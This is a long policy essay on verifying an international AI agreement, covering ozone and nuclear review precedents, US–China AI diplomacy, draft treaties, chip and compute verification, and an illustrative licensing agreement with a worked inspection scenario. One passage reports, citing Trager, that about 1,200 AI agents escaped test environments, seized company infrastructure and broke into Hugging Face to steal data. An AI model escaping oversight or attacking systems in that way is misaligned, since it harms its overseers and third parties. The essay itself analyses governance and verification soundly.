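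Defenders of review reply that the cost of compliance can fall. A firm timetable for phasing out a chemical gives manufacturers a reason to develop substitutes, which makes later cuts cheaper. Review also shows which countries need help, so the fund can spend its money there. And some governments moved toward compliance without being paid to. Israel used its own budget, and Saint Vincent brought its target date forward by eight years because the other parties rejected the first one.

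This reply is convincing for countries that want to comply but struggle to, which covers nearly all of the committee's cases. It is less convincing for a state that would gain a lot from cheating, and none of these three systems has much experience with such a state. The closest example is HFC-23, where the gain to any one factory is small and the parties still haven't found the cause after more than a decade.

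### What rival powers could borrow

The procedural parts of these systems would transfer most easily to an AI agreement. If a treaty fixes dates for reports, questions and answers, a government can ask its rival an awkward question without making an accusation. Similarly, if a secretariat can open a case based on the data, neither side has to lodge a complaint. Rivals could also agree on a list of responses in advance, as the Montreal parties did, so they don't have to invent one during a crisis.

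Measurements taken from outside a country would transfer too, as the use of satellites in arms control shows. But a global total is of limited use to rivals, who need to know which of them broke the agreement.

Aid would do much less in an AI agreement. It could help smaller members pay for inspectors, but the United States and China don't need the money. Suspending trade in one chemical is also a mild threat to a large economy that has other suppliers or makes its own.

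A government is even less likely to volunteer that it has broken an AI agreement. Israel could report its own breach because doing so did it little harm, and North Korea supplied the figures that showed it was in breach. A government that had secretly exceeded a limit on AI training, and hoped to gain a military lead from it, would have no reason to do either.

Consensus is another weak point. In November 2025 Russia blocked Czechia's nomination to the Implementation Committee, and the parties needed an extraordinary meeting the following July to settle the membership. According to the Ozone Secretariat, an official had warned that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the Protocol's 40-year history. The parties avoided a vote, and Azerbaijan was sitting on the committee four days later. If electing a member of an ozone committee can take eight months, rivals shouldn't rely on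 consensus to judge a serious breach. They would need a rule that lets the process continue over one party's objection.

Peer review like the nuclear convention's suits subjects on which rivals want each other to succeed. A reactor accident in one country can harm its neighbours and turn the public against nuclear power elsewhere, so regulators benefit from sharing what they know. American and Chinese officials might similarly compare how they stop criminals from stealing AI models, or how developers test a system before release. They would have far less reason to help each other check compliance with a limit on AI capabilities, since each might gain if the other fell behind.

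## What states have agreed on AI and what has been drafted

The first treaty devoted to AI opened for signature in September 2024 but does not yet bind anyone. The other main results of AI diplomacy are political commitments, forums for discussion, and one understanding that was not included in any written statement. None of them yet gives a government a way to check what another is doing.

| Item | Legal force on 5 December 2026 | Means of checking |
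|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Treaty, not yet in force | Reports to a Conference of the Parties, once in force |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (first held July 2026) | No duties for states | None; the panel studies the technology, not governments' conduct |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Political commitment | None announced |
| US–China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | Unwritten, with no sign that the leaders meant it to bind | None |
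| Decision on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Two more years of talks; legal force of any result left open | None yet |

### One ratification out of five

The Council of Europe's convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's member states. The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the European Union had ratified. The EU isn't a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are. A waiting period of at least three months follows, according to LexBlog, so even if all four ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention couldn't take effect before April 2027.

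Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while it decides whether to ratify. But the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments chose the binding form of a treaty but have so far used it mainly to show support for regulation based on human rights.

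Ratification often requires a parliamentary vote or new legislation, which may explain most of the delay. Portfolio adds a more political reason. Once the convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties will start interpreting it, and broad principles could gradually become shared expectations. If governments are hesitating over a body that can only make recommendations, keeping courts out of a treaty may not be enough to persuade them to join.

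The early declarations on private companies also suggest that the parties' duties will be uneven. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to these companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" instead. A future review meeting would have to compare parties that have made different commitments.

### The United Nations

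In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can impose duties on states. The panel has warned that the evidence governments need to regulate AI may arrive too late to be useful (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). At the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Geo News, *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future*, 2026).

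Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, said that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Some of his colleagues put more hope in technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking large AI models, and in July 2026 it launched an international effort, led by a Chinese state-backed research academy, to build a testing system around it.

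These standards are voluntary, but they could matter to a later treaty because governments can't review whether a model is too dangerous to release unless they agree on how to test it. Stokel-Walker points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe.

China has also set up its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it announced with 38 countries in July 2026. According to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, its purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI, which is a different task from checking what the leading developers do.

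### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

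Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. After a second summit, in Washington that September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for the two governments to discuss incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

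According to Trager (2026) in *Foreign Affairs*, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from their test environments at OpenAI in spring 2026. They took over part of the company's infrastructure and planned an attack on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Some of them then broke in and stole private information. If something similar happened at a Chinese company, the September announcement would not clearly require Beijing to tell Washington.

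The Cold War offers a model for adding a binding duty to such a channel. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963. In 1971 they signed a binding agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The agreement specified what each government had to report, without giving courts a role or requiring inspections. Lee suggests in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* that emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground for now. A short list of reportable incidents would be a modest next step, since neither the United States nor China would have to slow its development of AI.

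The US and Chinese governments expected an AI dialogue session in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By early December there was no public report that it had taken place.

The two presidents did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways:

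- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

These are different rules. If a commander started an air campaign and then let drones choose their own targets, this would break the first rule and comply with the third, and people could argue about whether it broke the second.

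VOA reports that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That aim is broader, and the remark as reported doesn't mention military decisions.

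An unwritten promise can bind a state. The Vienna Convention's rules cover only written treaties, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of other agreements. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But the minister had written down what he said, so the judges knew what Norway had promised. Bessent's three versions give a review meeting no comparable record.

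Compliance would be difficult to verify even with an agreed text. Satellite images can show a missile silo, but not whether an officer or a computer will decide when to fire. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as something each side thought wise for its own reasons, whatever the other did. If that is also true of the November understanding, neither side needs to verify it. But if either side thinks a fully automated force would win battles, little would stop it from abandoning the understanding.

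Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Autonomous weapons

Since 2013, governments have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that sets out general rules and leaves restrictions on particular weapons to separate protocols. In 1995 the parties adopted one such protocol, which banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely.

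Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting them at a conference in Geneva that November. Instead, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Campaigners said most countries supported work towards a new treaty and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

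The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Such a treaty could still set a standard for other countries, but the states most likely to build the weapons in large numbers would probably not join.

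### What the drafts would require

Researchers outside government have drafted much more demanding agreements. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a Californian research organisation that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Its draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China.

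The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, ban further training of an existing model above 10²³, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². For comparison, OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, released in 2020. The agreement would therefore stop companies from training new frontier models, though people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

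Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a less restrictive Conditional AI Safety Treaty in March 2025. The treaty would use a compute threshold to decide which projects need close oversight, without banning everything above it. Auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

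*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) discusses the form of a treaty more than particular limits. It considers a framework convention to which states would later add detailed protocols. Villalobos and Maas prefer a version that would cover a wide range of AI issues but include specific duties from the start wherever governments already agree. This would avoid the main weakness of the Council of Europe's convention, whose duties are mostly general.

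How quickly a framework convention leads to specific limits depends on how much the parties agree. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years after the framework convention on ozone. The climate convention dates from 1992, but its Kyoto Protocol didn't take effect until 2005. A framework convention on AI could quickly create a useful forum, but developers could release many new generations of models before the parties agreed to any limit on training.

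**Monitoring and judging breaches.** The MIRI draft provides for intrusive monitoring and has governments judge suspected breaches. Its technical body would track chips and inspect how their owners used them. Under Article XI, adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that suspected a breach would first ask the accused state for clarification, and could then take the matter to an executive council of member states. Council members may vote according to their alliances, a weakness the draft shares with the Convention.

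Scholefield and colleagues would give more power to experts. Their proposal would let safety institutes pause a training run, and because that decision would be a binding finding, it goes beyond diplomatic verification. The proposal also depends on institutes that aren't ready for that role. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the existing network, launched in 2024, left out China. Perfil observes that the American institute has since shifted its focus from safety to national security and competition. China would be unlikely to let that network pause a Chinese company's training run.

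A pause is a proportionate response to a dangerous training run, but someone has to enforce it. The MIRI draft goes furthest on enforcement. If there were credible evidence that a state was about to build superintelligence, the others could take "protective actions", even if that state had never joined the agreement. They would normally start with measures such as trade sanctions and visa bans, and could sabotage or attack the facilities as a last resort.

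This addresses the risk that a cheater gains a permanent lead, because other states could act before its AI system was finished. But its legal basis is doubtful. A treaty can't authorise force against a state outside it, and the UN Charter's rules prevail over any other agreement under Article 103. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, which most lawyers would not apply to the training of an AI model. Each government would also judge the evidence for itself, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war.

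### Loosening the limits and leaving

Parties that agree to cap training compute need a way to tighten the cap, not just conditions for relaxing it. As researchers find more efficient methods, developers can build more capable models with the same number of operations, so a fixed cap limits capabilities less over time. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ in three years.

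The rule for relaxing a cap also affects how many states stay in the agreement. If every party must agree, one government can hold the rest to limits that better safety research has made unnecessary, and they may leave. If a simple majority is enough, a cautious state might lose the protection it joined for.

The MIRI draft has no end date. Its withdrawal clause follows the NPT's but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

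This last condition is odd, because a state that leaves in order to train large models doesn't want to prove that it can't train them. It would cooperate only if it feared what the other states might do if it refused, so the condition depends heavily on the threat of protective actions. The condition could still work for a state that left for other reasons, such as the cost of inspections.

Finke's July 2026 proposal, which covers both relaxation and withdrawal, has a four-month notice period. The limits would normally still apply during that time, so the main purpose of the notice period is to let the other parties prepare. Within four months, they could stop chip exports to the departing state, but they probably couldn't build a large data centre. They could also start large training runs as soon as the limits ended. A longer notice period protects them better, but some governments would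 be less willing to sign an agreement that took a year to leave.

### The case for a treaty

AI executives asked the UN Security Council directly for international controls in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to ban the use of AI to build biological weapons, and to agree on how to verify what models can do and assess the risk of losing control of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both wanted limits that governments could verify, according to Business Today's *Poorly managed AI poses existential risk*.

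That month, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that warnings like these make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Harold Hongju Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama.

Other supporters want an outright ban. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that the safety tests and export controls adopted by the United States don't address the main danger, an AI system that no human can control. It also argues that no technical solution is in sight and that research on controlling AI is falling further behind AI's capabilities. If that is correct, even successful voluntary exchanges of safety advice would not remove the danger.

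The strongest part of the argument is its case for a limit that applies to every country, since one country's restraint does little if its rivals continue. It explains less well why the leading powers would accept such a limit. Executives who ask for controls may sincerely want them, but they would not have to open military data centres to foreign inspectors.

### The views of the two governments

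The United States rejects international regulation of AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the same Security Council session that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI's development "with new global governance structure". Trump has claimed that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president (quoted in Lagardien, 2026, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*). After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and would not be "putting on brakes".

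But the administration has shown some concern about AI. VOA reports that Trump has also said AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". In its talks with Beijing, his government didn't propose a treaty, but it agreed to a channel for incidents, which it could use without accepting any limit.

China speaks more favourably of international rules. It described its dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation and open-source development, and accused "certain major Powers" of trying to preserve a technological monopoly. A column in Jewish World Review reports that Chinese officials fear AI safety could become another justification for restricting their industry.

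Recent American policy gives them some reason for this. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. A cap negotiated while the United States is ahead might look to Beijing like an attempt to make the American lead permanent, while many Americans would see any cap as helping China catch up. An agreement would have to convince both governments that its main purpose wasn't to preserve or narrow that lead.

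China's support for rules in general doesn't show whether it would accept intrusive verification. Its public statements endorse human control but don't commit it to a particular limit or to inspections.

### Talks, standards and pressure from other countries

MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments should hold regular meetings of technical experts on a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and dangerous errors in critical infrastructure. They advise against aiming for a binding treaty or even shared norms. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, and could copy the other's methods. Neither would make its safety measures depend on a concession from the other. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, similarly advises the United States to hold talks without signing an agreement.

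Exchanging good practice suits measures that each country would want anyway. American officials benefit if Chinese developers stop criminals from using their models, and Chinese officials benefit if American developers do the same. It doesn't suit a cap on training, because each side would observe the cap only if it believed that the other was doing so too, and an exchange can't provide that assurance.

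MacCarthy and Schonander also discuss two more ambitious views. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and put modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander thought Triolo was hoping for too much. Ten weeks later the governments announced their incident channel, which was part of Triolo's proposal, but they published no red lines.

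Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged officials to discuss the loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of development, though it didn't expect a treaty. Such discussions wouldn't be binding, but they could show whether there was a limit both governments might accept.

Trager also sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now, and proposes an international standards body that governments could set up within months. Its members would agree on safety standards, such as independent testing of models and strict supervision of AI systems that develop their successors. Each government would write the standards into its own law. The body would certify countries that had done so, identify those that hadn't, and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries.

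The model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. When the FATF blacklists a country, banks tend to stop doing business there because they risk heavy fines and losing access to dollars. Breaking a political commitment can therefore have harsher consequences than breaking many treaties.

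Trager points out that American laws are public, so no inspectors are needed to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. To check what happens in practice, the body would collect data from the companies that supply computing power, and developers would share information under separate agreements. Compliance is harder to check because a company can break a reporting law without its government knowing, and a government may prefer not to look closely at a company it relies on for military work.

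The FATF has also been cautious with large countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but turned down Ukrainian requests to blacklist Russia. An AI standards body would face a similar decision if the United States or China failed to meet its standards.

Its main threat would be to cut off supplies. Trager mentions Dutch machines for printing chips, South Korean memory and Japanese materials. These give America's allies considerable leverage over China, and some over the United States. This leverage may not last. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own supply, but he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

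Countries without frontier developers could use access to their markets to promote AI safety. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for EU members and countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit only AI products that have passed safety tests and independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these countries to arrive at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 with a common position. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. Conditions on market access would give companies a reason to test the models they sell abroad, but would have much less effect on models that companies or armies keep for their own use.

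## A worked frontier AI agreement and what its reviewers could check

Governments can judge compliance with an AI agreement only if they can find out enough about each other's chips, data centres, models and research. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates how well states could verify several kinds of agreement if they signed them today, and how well they could after five years of serious work on verification. It finds that states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate some misuse of that knowledge. They couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after the five years. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would be hard to verify even then.

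Harack's team deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as developers being able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. This makes the five-year forecast more credible, but the forecast still depends on governments paying for new monitoring hardware. One scheme also needs a data centre that both sides trust. An agreement signed in the next year or two would have to start with cruder evidence.

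### Counting chips and finding data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure that monitored sites follow the rules.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory those processors need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If monitoring failed, governments could in principle halt production at a handful of factories.

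Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings that house just 15% of them, though it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could identify the owners of many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million without a known owner.

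Satellites are good at spotting the largest data centres, but detection gets much worse for smaller ones, and no method can rule out a site that a government is hiding. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, smaller sites will matter more. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three tasks to fail. They do not consider how other states should respond to a violation.

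Inspectors could check declared sites almost immediately if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips are not moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a remote version, in which an employee walks through the building with a video camera and an auditor chooses where to point it. Chips could also report their own location, but current security would not stop a well-resourced government from faking the signal.

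### Confirming what the chips are doing

A chip count doesn't show whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one for customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware-based ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on computing. Cloud companies' billing records and rough readings of power use are ready to use now. Software that looks for patterns in power and network use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only in cooperating data centres. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it.

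The tools that a treaty would need most are the least developed. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations might take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for governments to require the meter. Ansari notes that the European, American and British systems have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check.

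Engineers are also working on monitors outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) builds on proposals to check a cluster through its network connections, so the two sides would not need a processor they both trust. It does not settle whether the work an operator declares is allowed.

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the verification methods they examined would need years of research before they could be used, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Governments can therefore have fairly good verification soon if they accept inspectors, or less intrusive verification later if they fund the research. Rivals who fear spying will prefer the less intrusive methods, which won't be ready for several years.

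### Checking limits on research

Better algorithms can undo a limit on computing power, so some proposals would also restrict research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms for this:

- Eight are aimed at secret projects, such as protecting whistleblowers, interviewing researchers and carrying out international search warrants.
- Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as resident auditors and automated reviews of their code.
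- Five check how declared chips are used.
- Three try to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading, which isn't verification in the usual sense.

Governments could start quickly with whistleblowers, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees of the same company. Some of these methods have long precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an American programme for reporting financial crime has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010. Most methods for checking how chips are used need more research.

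The size of the field helps the reviewers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and promising ideas usually need large experiments to show whether they work. But researchers have developed many important ideas in experiments too small for any known method to detect. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a project without human experts has fewer people who might reveal it. He is unsure how well states could verify limits on research, which is a good reason to leave such limits out of a first agreement.

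| What reviewers want to know | What they can use now | What they could use with access | What needs new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the AI chips | Sales and production records | Counts and cameras at declared sites | Chips that reliably report their location |
| Whether there are hidden sites | Satellites for the largest sites, whistleblowers, intelligence | Electricity records, interviews | Dependable detection of small sites |
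| What a known site is computing | Very rough estimates from outside | Job logs, billing records, resident inspectors | Tamper-resistant meters, secure re-running of jobs |
| What a model can do | Public models and voluntary tests | Tests before release | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |
| Whether banned research is under way | Whistleblowers, published papers | Interviews, resident auditors | Automated monitoring that keeps secrets safe |

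### Why training compute is a weak measure on its own

Many proposals rely on training compute because it is easier to measure than danger, but recent evidence from Anthropic weakens the case for relying on it alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Outsiders had generally assumed it used more.

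Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said relying on it had already left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June.

backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the disclosure was bad news for most agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models may still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. Both may be right, since more efficient training methods gradually weaken any fixed threshold.

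OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. Kaplan finds it useful for research but inadequate as a limit, because the second stage, reinforcement learning, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities, while o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149.

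Both measures also ignore the computing power that developers use for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in this use accounts for much of Anthropic's recent speed-up, and that regulators should consider restricting the computing power used for experiments. Testing the finished model is an alternative to counting operations, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

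Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the company. A treaty can similarly use compute as one trigger among several and make the triggers easy to change.

### An illustrative agreement

The agreement below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It has twelve parties, including the United States and China. It bans only unlicensed training and untested deployment, and sets no cap on training. This makes it shallower than the drafts researchers have published, but easier to check with today's methods.

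> *Article 1 (licensing).* Each Party shall prevent any frontier training run within its jurisdiction or control, including by its own agencies, unless it has licensed the run in advance. It shall notify the other Parties of each licence at least 14 days before the run begins, stating the site, the planned training compute and the expected dates.
>
> *Article 2 (testing).* Each Party shall prevent any use of a frontier model, including by its developer, until the Party's national authority has reviewed the results of the tests in the Annex. The tests themselves are exempt.
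>
> *Article 3 (incidents).* Each Party shall require developers to report a serious incident to its national authority within 24 hours of discovering it. The Party shall notify the other Parties within 72 hours of learning of the incident. This Article applies to AI systems of any size.
>
> *Article 4 (queries).* A Party shall answer a written query about its compliance within seven days and shall cooperate with the review steps in the Annex. It may protect secrets, but shall then offer another way to answer the query.
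>
> *Article 5 (disputes).* The Parties shall settle disputes about this Agreement through consultation and the Review Meeting. No Party shall bring such a dispute before an international court or tribunal on any basis of jurisdiction, and nobody may invoke this Agreement directly in a domestic court. The general rules of international law on breach and countermeasures continue to apply.
>
> *Article 6 (technical annex).* The Annex defines the technical terms and sets out the required tests and the review steps. The Review Meeting shall revise it every year by a two-thirds vote. A revision binds each Party after 60 days, unless that Party objects in writing before then. If the Meeting adopts no new compute threshold in a given year, the existing one halves for every Party.

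Article 1 imposes a duty of result. If a company hides a run from its government, the government is in breach even if it tried hard to prevent this. Some states would find this unfair and ask for "reasonable measures" instead, but reviewers would then have to judge how hard a government had tried. It's simpler to keep the duty strict and make the response milder when the government was not at fault.

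The article also covers armed forces and intelligence agencies, and their inclusion will be the hardest part to negotiate. A party could keep a military model's purpose and design secret but would still have to disclose the run's site, compute and dates. If the parties exempted military runs altogether, a government could avoid the agreement by moving a project to its defence ministry.

Article 2 covers use inside the company because a developer could otherwise use an untested model to build its successor. Kaplan similarly suggests a delay before developers use frontier models for this. Article 3 also counts incidents involving small models, so the compute threshold can't create the gap McCandlish described.

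The first Annex could define a frontier training run as one that uses at least 10²⁵ operations, or one that the developer expects to produce a model exceeding a listed score on capability tests. The operation count would include reinforcement learning and the training of any earlier model the run builds on. If a model unexpectedly reached the score during training, its developer would have to stop and apply for a licence. The Annex could also require yearly totals of the computing used for experiments, as a separate warning sign.

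The threshold of 10²⁵ operations matches Anthropic's recommendation and the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model to have high-impact capabilities. It belongs in the Annex because experts disagree about it so much. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals to ban training above a fixed level, and the levels varied a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

A state that wants weaker rules can't get them by blocking every revision, because the threshold halves automatically and would fall from 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years. But the rule may eventually cover many harmless models, and national authorities would waste time licensing them.

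### A suspected training run

Suppose that the agreement is in force in early 2029. Satellites belonging to State A show that a data centre in State B has been running at high power since 1 January. A's export records suggest that it holds about 12,000 chips, and B has notified no licence for the site. The review would go as follows:

1. **1 March, query.** A sends B a written query that names the site and explains the suspicion, without having to reveal secret sources. B must now keep all its records and halt any unlicensed training there.
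2. **8 March, data.** B hands over its chip count, electricity records and job logs, or offers another way to answer.
3. **12 March, consultation.** Technical officials from the two governments meet in private for up to two days. If A is satisfied, the case ends.
4. **16 March, expert visit.** Three experts from a list that all the parties approved in advance, none of them from A or B, spend four days at the site. The visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the other ten parties vote to stop it.
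5. **26 March, report.** The experts send every party an account of the facts, without judging whether B broke the agreement.
6. **30 March, review finding.** The ten other parties vote. A finding of breach, or of no breach, needs seven votes. Otherwise the case remains unresolved.
7. **6 April, response.** If the finding is a breach, the agreed consequences begin.

The experts' most useful tool at the site would be what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. They would add up the work the chips could have done, subtract the work that B can prove they did, and check whether the remainder is enough for a banned run. From 1 January to 28 February, 12,000 chips provide about 17 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of 10²⁵ operations needs at least 2.8 million chip-hours. B can therefore show that the chips did not carry out a run that reached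 the compute threshold by accounting for more than about 14.2 million chip-hours.

If B can account for only 12 million, the remaining five million would be enough for a banned run if the chips worked at a little over half their top speed. This wouldn't prove that a run took place, because chips also sit idle and logs have gaps. The experts would have to look for other evidence, such as stored copies of a new model, or staff whose accounts of their work don't match the logs. If they suspected B had split the run between sites, they would also need similar records from the other sites.

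Job logs can be false too. The best check would be to repeat a sample of the jobs on a computer that both states trust, but Scher and Thiergart say one would be hard to build. Until one exists, the experts would have to watch B repeat the jobs on its own equipment, which is weaker evidence.

If the site was running an old model for customers, the parties would vote for a finding of no breach and publish it. The Biological Weapons Convention could never clear an innocent state in this way. If a company had trained a model without telling B's government, B would be in breach, but a sensible response would be a plan with a deadline, say 30 April, for B to test the model and penalise the company. The parties would reserve harsher measures for a training run that the government had ordered or knowingly allowed.

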